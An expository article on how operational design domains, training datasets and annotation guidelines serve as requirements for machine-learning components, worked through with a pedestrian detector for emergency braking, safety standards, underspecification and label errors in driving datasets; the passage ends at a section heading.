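# Operational design domains and training datasets as requirements for machine learning components

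## What a requirement is, and why learned components strain the idea

An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions, such as road types, weather, light and traffic, in which a driving system should work. A training dataset is a collection of examples, typically images labelled by people, from which a program acquires its behaviour. Engineers can use both as requirements. This has become necessary as more systems include learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Safety engineers check conventional software against a written specification, but nobody has a complete specification for a component that, for example, recognises pedestrians.

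### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

In everyday use, engineers treat "requirement" and "specification" as near synonyms. Computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson distinguished them in a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", and university courses have adopted their definitions, as in the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*. Zave and Jackson separate the machine, which is the computer and software that a project will build, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people will install the machine and judge its effects. A requirement is something the customer wants to be true in the environment. A domain assumption is something that is true there whatever the machine does. A specification describes behaviour only at the boundary, using events and states that the machine and environment share, such as a button press, a sensor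 reading or a command to a motor.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation between them as

E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the assumptions about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol before R means that R follows by deduction. If E is true of the world and the machine satisfies S, then R holds, and an engineer can show this without knowing anything more about the world. Zave counts it among the merits of the framework that it fixes what it means to have finished the work on requirements.

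Jackson's example is a lift. The requirement is that the car rises to a floor and stops there, but the machine can only switch a motor and read sensors in the shaft. Two facts about the equipment connect these actions to where the car stops. The sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. So the specification "switch the motor off when the sensor comes on" leaves the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn parts stretched those 8 inches to 12, the same program would still satisfy its specification, but passengers would face a step of nearly four inches.

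A system can therefore fail even when every line of code is correct. Kästner's textbook chapter *Gathering Requirements* adds the condition that the implementation must satisfy the specification, then lists where an error can occur: in the requirement, the assumptions, the specification, the fit between them, or the code. His example of a false assumption is the 1993 crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904 at Warsaw. The requirement was that the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown, must not engage in the air. Software cannot directly detect whether an aircraft is in the air, so the designers relied on sensor readings. The software treated the aircraft as landed if each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels turned faster than 72 knots. On a wet runway in strong wind, the wheels aquaplaned and one landing gear carried too little weight. The software followed its specification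 and blocked the reversers for several seconds while the aircraft was already on the ground. Kästner considers wrong assumptions a much more pressing problem than coding mistakes in almost all discussions of safety, though he gives no numbers.

### A pedestrian detector for emergency braking

For example, a car might have a camera behind the windscreen. A perception component, which turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, receives each image and outputs boxes around the pedestrians in it. A second, hand-written component calculates how soon the car would reach each person and applies the brakes when that time gets too short.

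The requirement is that the car does not hit people in its path. It needs a limit, since no brake can help someone who steps out two metres ahead. The detector's specification is that it takes in pixels and outputs boxes within a fixed time. The requirement and the specification share no terms, so assumptions have to connect them: there is enough light for the camera to register a person, the lens is clean, the road gives grip, and people move at walking or running speed and do not stay hidden until the last moment.

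Some illustrative numbers show how much hangs on the road alone. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. If half a second passes between the image and full braking, and the tyres allow a deceleration of 7 m/s², the stopping distance is

v·t + v²/2a = 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 metres.

A specification that the detector must output a box for anyone within 25 metres then satisfies the requirement with about four metres to spare. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 31 metres. The detector still outputs a box at 25 metres, as specified, but the car reaches the person at about 25 km/h.

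The assumptions also include the driver, and how far engineers may rely on one depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes the usual scale, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed together while the driver watches the road throughout. At Level 3, the system drives by itself inside its ODD, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 system does not need the driver to take over inside its ODD; Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, places Waymo's cars at this level. Under SAE International's 2018 edition of the scale, emergency braking alone does not count as driving automation, because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. From Level 3 upwards, avoiding crashes is part of the automated system's task, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions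 for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

In Jackson's relation, engineers at Level 2 and below can include in E the assumption that "an attentive driver will usually brake as well". At Level 3 they can't assume this while the system is driving, so S must compensate. Manufacturers are also liable from Level 3 upwards, which S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) gives as one reason, along with cost and weak demand, why BMW and Mercedes-Benz are pulling back from Level 3.

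### How a detector acquires its behaviour

Engineers build such a detector by supervised learning. People draw boxes around the pedestrians in many images, and these labels become the ground truth, the answers that count as correct. A training algorithm then adjusts the numerical parameters of a model, usually a neural network, until its outputs on the images come close to the labels. Developers normally divide the labelled images into separate sets. They use the training set to fit the parameters and the validation set to choose among versions of the model. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to estimate how often the finished detector errs on images not used in its training.

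That estimate is limited because, as Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) point out in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, developers usually split a single pool of data into training and test sets. The test images therefore resemble the training images, but nobody knows how closely either set resembles what the camera will record on the road. A detector whose images all show summer streets can score very well, but the score doesn't measure its performance in snow.

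A detector misses when it draws no box around a real pedestrian, and it gives a false alarm when it draws a box where there is no pedestrian. Most detectors attach a confidence score to each box, and developers choose the score above which a box counts. Lowering this threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, which are also dangerous because a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. In practice no detector eliminates both errors, so limits on them are set as rates. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a pedestrian braking system in simulation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The paper allows a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres. It also requires that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

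### The assumption of full specification in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, which concerns harm from malfunctions. Engineers who follow it first list hazards, rate their risk and set a safety goal for each. In the running example, the hazard is that the car fails to brake for a person, and the goal is that it brakes. The engineers refine the goal into functional requirements, then technical requirements, then software requirements and finally code, using stricter methods where the risk is higher. They usually draw the process as a V, with refinement down the left arm and testing up the right. At each step down, someone verifies the more detailed description against the one above it, so a reviewer can trace any piece of behaviour back to the hazard it addresses.

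This works only if the behaviour is fully specified at each level. Spanfelner and colleagues pointed out this assumption in 2012, and Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) asked in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* what happens to it when a training set replaces a specification. A training set gives the correct outputs for some inputs but does not define them for any other image, so engineers have no way to confirm that the detector always handles the hazard. Training cannot replace verification either. The algorithm fits the model to the examples, so we would expect the model to agree with them even if they were inadequate.

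Salay and colleagues suspect that even a more patient team could not write the specification. "Pedestrian" is a human category, and they cite psychological research suggesting that rules capture such categories only in part and that people also need examples. A dictionary definition is little help. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) tries "a person going on foot" but then proposes "person" instead, to match what the designers meant.

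Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, illustrate the difficulty with sufficient and necessary conditions for being a pedestrian. Under a sufficient condition, anything standing upright with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head in the right arrangement is a pedestrian. A necessary condition rules things out, such as anything eight feet tall or more. They add that both conditions hold only with high likelihood. The conditions don't settle the cases in between, which include wheelchair users, people half hidden by parked cars, dogs and litter bins. Even the sufficient condition is of little use to a programmer, because "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian".

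Jackson had already noticed that words for things in the world are hard to define. It is unclear, for example, whether a cancelled flight is a flight. But in his scheme this vagueness stays on the environment's side of the boundary. There is no doubt whether someone pressed a key on a keyboard, so a specification that mentions only such shared events can be exact. A pedestrian detector does not keep this separation, because its input is an exact array of numbers but the right output depends on whether those numbers depict a pedestrian, which is a fact about the street. "Draw a box around every pedestrian" therefore looks like a specification but does not meet Jackson's rule that engineers must be able to show a specification satisfiable without appeal to the environment.

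Salay and colleagues do not rule out learned components in cars, because some levels of the development process still allow ordinary requirements. "Identify pedestrians" is abstract, but it is complete, and engineers can trace it to the hazard. They can also specify what the training, validation and test sets must contain and check the collected data against that. It remains hard to show that the data requirements are complete, so Salay and colleagues propose using coverage, the share of defined conditions that a dataset contains, as a surrogate, much as software testers already do. Partial specifications also help, such as a maximum height that filters out some false alarms. For the riskiest functions, Salay and colleagues doubt that better data alone will ever be enough. They want redundancy, for instance two detectors with different models and training sets, whose disagreement signals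 a possible failure.

This is a fair reply, but it is missing a step. A team can show that its data meet the data requirements and that identifying pedestrians addresses the hazard, but it cannot deduce from the data's compliance that the detector will identify pedestrians. Its only evidence for that step is an error estimate from a test set.

Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure the loss by judging which of the methods recommended in ISO 26262 remain usable, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods become unusable, even if engineers can read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, such as a neural network, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods do. The scores depend on Salay and Czarnecki's own judgement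 of each method, but they suggest that a missing specification harms testing far more than an opaque model does. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) still describes data requirements as a challenge, and observes that assumptions about the operating context are often left implicit in the choice of training data.

### Specification gaps and unmet requirements

Suppose the detector misses a man kneeling to change a tyre. If the data requirements called for kneeling people, the miss is an unmet requirement, and engineers can work on the model or the training until the detector meets it. If the images showed only upright people, and the requirements, the ODD and the labelling instructions all omitted posture even though it mattered, the miss comes from a specification gap. More training on the same images will not reliably fix the miss, and a test set from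 the same pool will not reveal it.

ISO 21448, a newer safety standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, similarly divides functional insufficiencies into specification insufficiencies and performance insufficiencies. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), the standard offers general guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but no method for finding specification insufficiencies. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example of each type: a driving system description that omits potholes, and a perception requirement that no current system can fulfil with certainty.

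Whether an error counts as a gap in the requirements or a failure to meet them depends on how detailed the requirements are expected to be. "Identify pedestrians" covers a kneeling man, so a reader who accepts that level of detail will find hardly any gaps and will attribute the errors to the detector. One who expects a separate entry for every posture, garment and kind of light will find gaps almost everywhere. Any count of failures by cause therefore depends on the level of detail chosen. A workable rule is to ask whether anything in the documents or data would have led a tester to check the behaviour beforehand.

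Under a limit of 7%, a detector can miss a person and remain within its specification. Even if the documents covered the situation, the car may then hit someone, so the requirement is unmet although the component did what its specification allowed. The limit protects people only if misses do not cluster. If each image carried an independent 7% chance of a miss, the detector would miss a person five times in a row in about two of every million sequences of five images. But a person in dark clothing whom the detector misses in one image will look much the same in the next, so the detector is more likely to miss them again.

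## The training dataset as a specification

Salay and colleagues doubted that a training set could replace a specification, because it gives the correct output for only some images. Engineers who work on certification, the process by which an authority accepts a system as safe enough for service, are more hopeful. Although nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, almost anyone can draw boxes around the people in a photograph. Each labelled image is then an example of the intended behaviour. A large collection of examples might replace the missing definition, with training filling in the behaviour for unlabelled images.

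Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification*, call the dataset, "to some extent", an enumerated version of the high-level specification. This view is attractive because, in Jackson's terms, the pixels and the box coordinates both lie at the machine's boundary, so an engineer can check a detector's output against a label without going to look at the street. The word "pedestrian" is still vague, but the labeller has already decided how to apply it in each image.

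Words alone are a poor way to specify what a machine learning component must recognise. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) points out that the dictionary definition of a pedestrian excludes wheelchair users, and that replacing "pedestrian" with "person" leads only to "human", which also needs a definition. A few dozen labelled images of wheelchair users show that they count as pedestrians, at least if they look like the people in the images. The paper concludes that engineers must treat the dataset as part of the system specification, and that for some functions data may be the only possible specification. The first claim is more cautious and leaves room for written requirements alongside the images.

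### Validity, completeness and innocuity

If a dataset is a specification, it should meet the standards engineers apply to specifications. Picard and colleagues worked out what this means for a system that recognises railway signals, a task train drivers do by eye. The learned component receives a colour image and a box around the signal, and outputs the signal's state.

Existing safety standards already cover some kinds of data, such as aircraft navigation databases. Completeness is easy to state and check for such a database, which must contain, for example, every runway and taxiway in France. The program that reads the database also limits what the aircraft can do with it. Image datasets used for training differ in both respects, because the possible views of a signal are endless and the data largely determine how the trained component behaves.

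Picard and colleagues require validity, meaning that every input-output pair agrees with the high-level specification and that someone confirms this before training. For the pedestrian detector, the boxes in each image would have to enclose all the people and nothing else.

They also require the dataset to be complete, by which they mean representative of all foreseeable operating conditions. The signal recogniser has to work "day and night", which engineers can turn into a range of light levels. But most features that matter don't appear in the high-level requirement, so someone has to identify them. Train drivers can report from experience that speed and changes of contrast make signals harder to read. Other features, such as temperature, make no difference to a driver but might affect a learned component. Picard and colleagues therefore propose following the light from the signal to the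 sensor and asking at each point what could alter the image. Factors found this way include rain, camera vibration and the banking of the track, which tilts the signal in the image.

For the pedestrian detector, the same exercise would trace light from the sun or a street lamp through rain and the windscreen to the lens. This is a good way to find physical influences on the pixels. It seems less likely to lead engineers to record whether a person is near a pedestrian crossing, since that doesn't affect how light reaches the camera.

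Innocuity means that the dataset specifies nothing besides the intended function, or that engineers can show any extra behaviour to be harmless. In a well-known violation, a classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Delseny and colleagues list identifying such behaviours after training and deciding whether to accept them as an open challenge.

To make all this checkable, Picard and colleagues use three documents. A dataset definition standard gives general advice, with about 50 recommendations in its first version. A dataset requirement specification states what the particular dataset must contain, and a dataset verification plan gives a test for each of those requirements. One test checks the height of the sun, which changes shadows and glare. A program calculates the sun's height for every image from the time and the camera's position, then compares the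 distribution of heights with the one in the requirement specification, allowing an error of 10% in each category. The team has to write the verification plan before it collects images, because this test is impossible if the camera did not save its position.

Another recommendation is not to split successive video frames between the training and test sets, because the frames are almost identical and the test score would be misleadingly high.

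These procedures show that a dataset meets its requirements, but Picard and colleagues do not report whether a recogniser trained on such a dataset makes fewer mistakes. Showing that a dataset is representative is also harder than plotting a histogram of sun heights. Delseny and colleagues argue that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. They contrast street video with a collection of nearly 90,000 mammograms, which all show the same part of the body and come from a carefully calibrated process. For images of open scenes, they think engineers can sometimes detect that a dataset is unrepresentative but cannot guarantee in advance that it is representative.

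### Test data as requirement, training data as design

Kuwajima and colleagues at the car-parts supplier DENSO distinguish between test data, which act as the requirements specification, and training data, which act as the design specification. The supplier and its customer agree at the start of development on what the test data must look like. The engineers then choose whatever training data produce a model that performs well on the test data. Because they cannot design millions of parameters by hand, they design the images from which the model learns those parameters.

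Kuwajima and colleagues illustrate the requirement with two kinds of table. An environment matrix gives the share of test data for each condition:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 40% | 30% |
| Rainy | 20% | 10% |

A test set of 2,000 images would then have 800 from fine days and 200 from rainy nights. For each condition, a performance matrix sets the results that the model must reach. In the example for fine days, the model must classify 90% of pedestrians correctly and may misclassify 10% as vehicles, but it must classify only 80% of vehicles correctly. The requirement is stricter for pedestrians because many people are out in fine daytime weather. The numbers are only illustrative. A detector can also miss an object by drawing no box, so its matrix would need another column.

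The advantage of separate matrices shows up in a small calculation. Suppose that pedestrians are spread over the four conditions in the same shares as the images, and that a detector misses 2% of them in three conditions but half of them on rainy nights. Its overall miss rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%,

which is inside the 7% limit in the safety case for SMIRK. A requirement for rainy nights alone would reject the detector at once.

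This division also means that the training data need not follow the agreed shares. A team may collect a much larger share of night images than the car will encounter, provided that the test data still follow the agreed shares. Picard and colleagues want representative data for both training and testing, but they accept a deliberate bias if the engineers can justify it, for instance because it makes the system err towards safety. The agreed shares can also become outdated. Kuwajima and colleagues warn that road conditions drift away from those in the test data, so a team has to keep comparing the two after the car is on sale.

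### Why many models fit the same data

Training is supposed to supply the behaviour between and beyond the labelled cases. A finite set of cases never fixes that behaviour by itself. Take three examples of a function, in which the inputs 1, 2 and 3 have the outputs 1, 2 and 3. The rule y = x fits them, and so does

y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

For an input of 4, the simple rule gives 4 and the longer one gives 10. The examples do not favour either answer. People prefer y = x because it is simpler, but that preference for simplicity is an assumption they bring to the data.

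A neural network has far more adjustable parameters than a cubic curve. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the images in random order, so different runs produce different models, many of which fit the training images about equally well. They often perform about equally well on the held-out test images too, because those images come from the same pool as the training images. The differences between the models appear when the camera records something that the pool rarely or never contained.

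Suppose a test set contains 2,000 pedestrians, 10 of whom are away from a crossing. One detector has learned to detect people wherever they are. Another has learned to detect people only when a crossing's stripes or signals are close by. If neither makes any other mistake, the first finds 100% of the pedestrians and the second finds 99.5%.

Real detectors also make other mistakes. If each misses another 5% of pedestrians for ordinary reasons, the scores become 95.0% and about 94.5%. With 2,000 pedestrians, the standard error of each score is about half a percentage point, so either score could easily change by as much as the difference between them on a new test set of the same size. Both detectors satisfy a 7% limit on misses, and a team might choose between them based on speed or memory use.

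The test set in this example may be representative. If one pedestrian in 200 really is away from a crossing, 94.5% is a sound estimate of how often the crossing detector finds a pedestrian, but the car will still not brake for anyone who crosses elsewhere.

The crossing detector finds none of those 10 people, so scoring them separately exposes the fault. But 10 images are too few to show that a detector is reliable away from crossings. A detector with a true miss rate of 26% there would still find all 10 people about one time in twenty, assuming the images were independent. Separate scoring also requires that someone thought beforehand that crossings might matter and recorded where each person stood.

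This freedom is called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, identified it as a key reason why models behave unexpectedly badly in real use. They defined a training process as underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe it as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the training process enforces.

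They trained sets of models by almost the same process, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. In one experiment they trained 50 models of ResNet-50, then a common image classifier. The 50 models performed practically the same on the standard test images of ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. The researchers then tested them on versions of the photographs with blur, coarse pixels and other damage. On some of these tests, performance varied between models by orders of magnitude more than on the clean images. A model that did well on one kind of damage did not necessarily do well on another.

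The ratio is large partly because the spread on clean images was so small, and the absolute differences in accuracy may have been modest. But if the data specify the behaviour, the seed should not matter at all. Using a large quantity of data did not remove the effect either. D'Amour and Heller found a similar pattern in a larger model that had already learned from 300 million images, when they varied the seed only in the last stage of training.

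The experiments on medical models were closer to practical use. The performance of models for detecting eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Models for recognising skin conditions had stable overall performance across seeds, but their accuracy for particular skin types varied. The experiments show that the problem arises in several fields, even when the code contains no mistake. They did not include a pedestrian detector, so they do not measure the size of the problem on the road.

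D'Amour and Heller distinguish underspecification from older explanations of failure, such as badly chosen data or a training problem that does not match the application. The distinction matters for learned shortcuts, in which a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. If nearly all the pedestrians in the images stood at crossings, and crossings were much easier to recognise at night than people, a detector that relied on the stripes could score higher than one that relied on the person. Most seeds would then lead to the wrong behaviour. Under underspecification, the two behaviours score about equally well on the data, and which one the model learns is a matter of chance. More thorough training on the same data would strengthen the shortcut in the first case and still leave the result to chance in the second.

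D'Amour and Heller suggest specifying further tests, suited to the application, for requirements beyond accuracy on held-out data. A later abstract of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* includes validation in the process that can be underspecified. On that definition, a team can reduce underspecification by adding a test that distinguishes the competing models, without changing the training images. The team still has to know which tests to add. *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (2026) observes that the field still needs a systematic process for modelling and reasoning about such requirements.

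### Data as evidence

Ordinary specifications are incomplete too, but the programmer who fills the gaps usually knows what the software is for, and would ask before writing a braking function that ignores people away from crossings. A training algorithm is guided by that purpose only through the data and the error measure that the engineers chose. The crossing detector and the people detector satisfy the data almost equally well, so if the data were the specification, the two would be about equally acceptable. Engineers reject the crossing detector, so they must have a requirement that is not in the data.

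This supports a different account, in which the requirement exists apart from the dataset. The data are then evidence of what the requirement means in particular cases, or raw material from which training produces an implementation. Picard and colleagues provide some support for this account. They compare the role of data in machine learning to that of binary code, the form of a program that a computer executes, which is far removed from a specification. Their validity check also depends on a requirement outside the dataset, because a reviewer who finds an unmarked pedestrian and corrects the label needs such a requirement to judge the label wrong.

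Matching the training data exactly is also a poor goal, whereas a conventional program is finished once it satisfies every clause of its specification. Deep networks can easily fit randomly assigned labels, a finding that Kuwajima and colleagues cite, so a network can reproduce every training label without learning anything useful for new images.

Kästner (2025) argues in *Machine Learning in Production* that engineers use machine learning because they do not know how to specify the function. Since they have no definition of a correct component, they ask whether it works well enough on average, on test data or inside a particular system. He describes this as a shift from deductive to inductive reasoning. Jackson's relation E, S ⊢ R is a deduction, and if an average over a sample of images replaces S, the conclusion becomes probabilistic. Kästner does not think learned components are unique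 in this respect. Comprehensive formal specifications are rare in ordinary software too, and engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable parts.

The evidence account better describes the role of the data, particularly the training data. It explains why engineers correct labels and why they reject a model that fits the images but for the wrong reason. The practical strength of the enumerated-specification account is that it treats the images as a safety document, so somebody must review them and answer for what they omit. Test data are closer to a specification than training data are, because a supplier and a customer can agree to accept a detector based on how it performs on them. But words such as "rainy nights, 10%" express what they agree on better than the images do, because a reader can see from the words which conditions are missing.

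### Who reviews the data, and what counts as a defect

If the dataset is a specification, people other than data scientists should also review it before training. Picard and colleagues assign the review to three experts. An application expert, who knows the operating conditions and the consequences of errors, is mainly responsible for the dataset's representativeness. A sensor expert considers how the camera or compression might distort the images, and a machine learning expert checks the dataset's size, the consistency of its labels and the separation of training from test images. They regard using an off-the-shelf dataset or recording system as a common but bad practice.

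If the training dataset is treated as evidence, safety engineers and the customer review the written requirement, and people with statistical training judge whether the data support a claim about that requirement. Those judging the data would ask who collected the images, where, and which people or conditions the collection probably left out. They might accept a ready-made dataset for training but not as support for a safety claim.

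The accounts also imply different responses to labelling errors. If the labels are the specification, a labeller who leaves a wheelchair user unmarked has introduced an error into a safety document, and the team should correct it and look for similar errors, perhaps in the labelling instructions. A statistician who treats the labels as evidence would call the omission a measurement error and may tolerate a small number of them in the training set. This is reasonable when the errors are random, but if every labeller leaves out wheelchair users, the errors are systematic and a larger dataset will repeat them.

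If the test set is a specification, a detector that misses one correctly labelled person in it has done the wrong thing, whereas if the test set is evidence, the miss only counts towards a rate, and the defect is a rate above the limit. Teams treat it as evidence, since none withholds a detector until it finds every person in every test image. Kuwajima and colleagues met the same problem when they checked a standard set of software quality measures against the characteristics of learned models. Only 20 of the 1,464 combinations they examined caused a problem, but one of the measures affected was the number of incorrect functions. In emergency braking, for example, nobody can say whether detecting people with umbrellas and detecting people with bags are one function or two, so nobody can count how many functions are incorrect.

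The two accounts differ most when the component misses a pedestrian who is away from a crossing and resembles no one in the training images. Someone who treats the dataset as the specification will call this a specification gap, because no example covered the case. If the requirement is instead "identify pedestrians" and the dataset is only raw material, the miss is an unmet requirement caused by poor data. The team would collect the same images either way, but the failure would be categorized differently in a fault study.

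## Annotation guidelines and the definition of classes

An annotation guideline lists the classes to mark, such as pedestrian and cyclist, and gives rules for drawing the boxes and deciding unclear cases. The requirement "identify pedestrians" leaves many of these decisions open, so the guideline largely determines who counts as a pedestrian in the ground truth. If every labeller leaves wheelchair users unmarked, for example, the likely cause is the guideline.

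### Who counts, and where the box ends

Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) define classes for an emergency braking system in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*. A pedestrian is any live person on foot, whether walking, running or standing, including someone pushing a scooter. The word "live" excludes figures on posters. A rider is any person on a bicycle, e-scooter or skateboard. The distinction matters because riders move faster, so the car has to brake earlier for them. Under a separate rule, labellers ignore reflections in shop windows, which could otherwise make the car brake unnecessarily.

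Some people are still hard to classify under these definitions. Peng and colleagues put wheelchair users among the riders, with an extra label because they move slowly, although most people would probably call them pedestrians. Either choice works if the car brakes for both classes. The man kneeling to change a tyre is a harder case. He is alive and not on a vehicle, but he is not walking, running or standing, so a labeller who reads the definition literally has no class for him.

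Labellers also need to know where a box ends. When a parked car hides the lower half of a child, they can box the visible part or estimate the whole body. Suppose a camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The feet of a child standing 14 metres away would appear 100 pixels below the horizon. If the child is 1.2 metres tall and the lower half is out of sight, a box around the visible part ends only 57 pixels below the horizon. A program that calculates distance from the bottom of the box then gets

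1.4 × 1,000 / 57 ≈ 24.5 metres.

The car in the earlier example needs 20.7 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it would seem to have enough room to stop when it is already too close. Peng and colleagues therefore have labellers draw the box around the full estimated body, including the position of the feet on the ground.

### From a guideline to a test score

Suppose a guideline for the pedestrian detector has only one class, "pedestrian", and no rule for e-scooters. A labeller asks about a woman riding one, and the supervisor decides that a person on a vehicle is not a pedestrian. From then on, the labellers draw no boxes around scooter riders.

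In training, everything outside an annotated box is background. Whenever the model draws a box around an unannotated scooter rider, the training algorithm counts it as a false alarm and adjusts the parameters to make such boxes less likely. A scooter rider looks much like someone standing still, but the model can tell them apart by the handlebar and the board. It may therefore learn to give riders such a low confidence score that the car does not brake for them.

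The same labellers then prepare the test set. Say it shows 2,000 people on foot, whom they box, and 60 scooter riders, whom they don't. Two detectors each miss 100 of the people on foot and raise 100 ordinary false alarms. They differ only in how they treat the riders:

| | Detector that ignores riders | Detector that finds riders |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in the test | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| False alarms in the test | 100 | 160 |
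| Share of all 2,060 people missed | 7.8% | 4.9% |

Both detectors meet the 7% limit in the test, but one would exceed it if the test included the riders. The safer detector scores worse because the test counts its 60 correct boxes as false alarms. Neither a larger test set nor separate scores for night or rain would reveal the mistake, because no image has labels for the riders.

Inconsistent labelling is easier to notice. If half the labellers had boxed the riders, the detector's predictions would conflict with many of the test labels whatever it predicted, and an engineer who looked through the errors would see that many involved scooters.

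Before the supervisor's decision, the specification had a gap because no document covered the scooter rider. The decision added a rule that covered her, but the rule was wrong. The guideline no longer has a gap, and a detector that follows the rule meets it, but the detector still fails the requirement that the car should not hit people.

### Agreement between labellers

A common check on labels is to give two people the same images and compare their answers. Suppose another guideline does have a rider class but doesn't mention scooters, and two labellers classify the same 100 scooter riders:

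| | B: pedestrian | B: rider |
|---|---|---|
| A: pedestrian | 40 | 10 |
| A: rider | 20 | 30 |

They agree on 70 of the 100, but some of this agreement would arise even if they were guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Labeller A chose "pedestrian" for 50% of the people and B for 60%. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose "pedestrian" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases and "rider" in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is then

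(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so 0.40 is a sign that the guideline does not settle the question.

The team might respond with a rule that anyone on a scooter is a rider. Suppose that, in a new sample of 50 walkers and 50 scooter riders, two labellers agree on 98 people and each labels 50 of the 100 as pedestrians. Kappa rises to (0.98 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.96. But if the detector learns only from the pedestrian class, and the car brakes only for what it detects, the new rule removes every scooter rider from the people the car will brake for. Kappa measures how consistently labellers apply a rule, so a high value doesn't show that the rule is a good one. If it is calculated only from the classes of boxed objects, it also leaves out anyone whom neither labeller boxed.

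### Relabelling driving datasets

To find a shared mistake, someone has to check the images again under different rules. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* for the pedestrians in KITTI, a street-scene dataset used as a benchmark since 2012. They replaced the question "Is the object a pedestrian?" with two simpler ones, whether it is a real human and what the person is doing. Eleven people answered each question for every box. The researchers collected more answers where these people disagreed, and used the share of each answer as its probability. A scooter rider, unlike a poster, counts as a real human, and the recorded answer "riding" lets a development team include riders if it later decides that the car should brake for them too. Asking only the single pedestrian question introduced several hundred errors compared with the full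 procedure.

Penquitt and colleagues found 228 people with no box and another 156 with badly fitting boxes in 1,497 images that originally had 896 pedestrian boxes. These counts leave out people less than 25 pixels tall and most of those in regions that KITTI marks as "don't care". The paper reports an error rate of 18% to 49%, depending on settings such as the minimum height. Its counts give a lower rate, about 13% by the same formula, if only the 129 clear errors at least 40 pixels tall are included. With the camera assumed earlier, an adult is 40 pixels tall at about 42 metres, so the lower rate is more relevant to braking in a city.

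*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to all the main classes in KITTI and to three other datasets, including Cityscapes, which also shows street scenes. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the original labels. "Clear" means at least 40 pixels tall with a probability of at least 0.8.

| | KITTI, all | KITTI, clear | Cityscapes, all | Cityscapes, clear |
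|---|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 57.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Badly fitting box | 18.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Most of the missing KITTI boxes belong to small or ambiguous objects, and KITTI's labellers left some of those regions out on purpose, so not all of these omissions are errors. Even so, a few per cent of large, clear objects have no box or a poor one, which is a lot when the limit on misses is 7%. Experts who checked a sample of KITTI images found that the new labels still missed 11.6% of the visible objects, compared with 41.5% for the original labels.

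Changing the labels had a large effect on test scores. The usual score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines misses, false alarms and the fit of the boxes. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 on those labels and 27.3 on the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects named in text, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues think it improved because some of its apparent false alarms were real objects that had no box in the original labels, as with the scooter riders in the example. The two detectors ranked in the opposite order on KITTI's new labels, although Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable across the datasets.

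This is good evidence that testing a detector on labels that follow its training guideline can overstate its performance. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the developers may have wanted the detector to ignore tiny, distant cars. On Cityscapes, where the two sets of labels differ less, every detector scored somewhat higher on the new labels. These comparisons change only the test labels, so they don't show how much a detector would improve if trained on corrected ones.

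Relabelling everything is expensive, so researchers have tried using detectors to find the errors. In the 2026 study, the simplest method worked best. It listed Grounding DINO's boxes that matched no label for a person to review, most confident first. On KITTI, this found 62% of the errors, and 57% of the boxes it flagged were real errors. The detector should be trained on other labels, since one trained under the faulty guideline has learned to ignore the same people the labels omit.

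### Why guidelines go wrong
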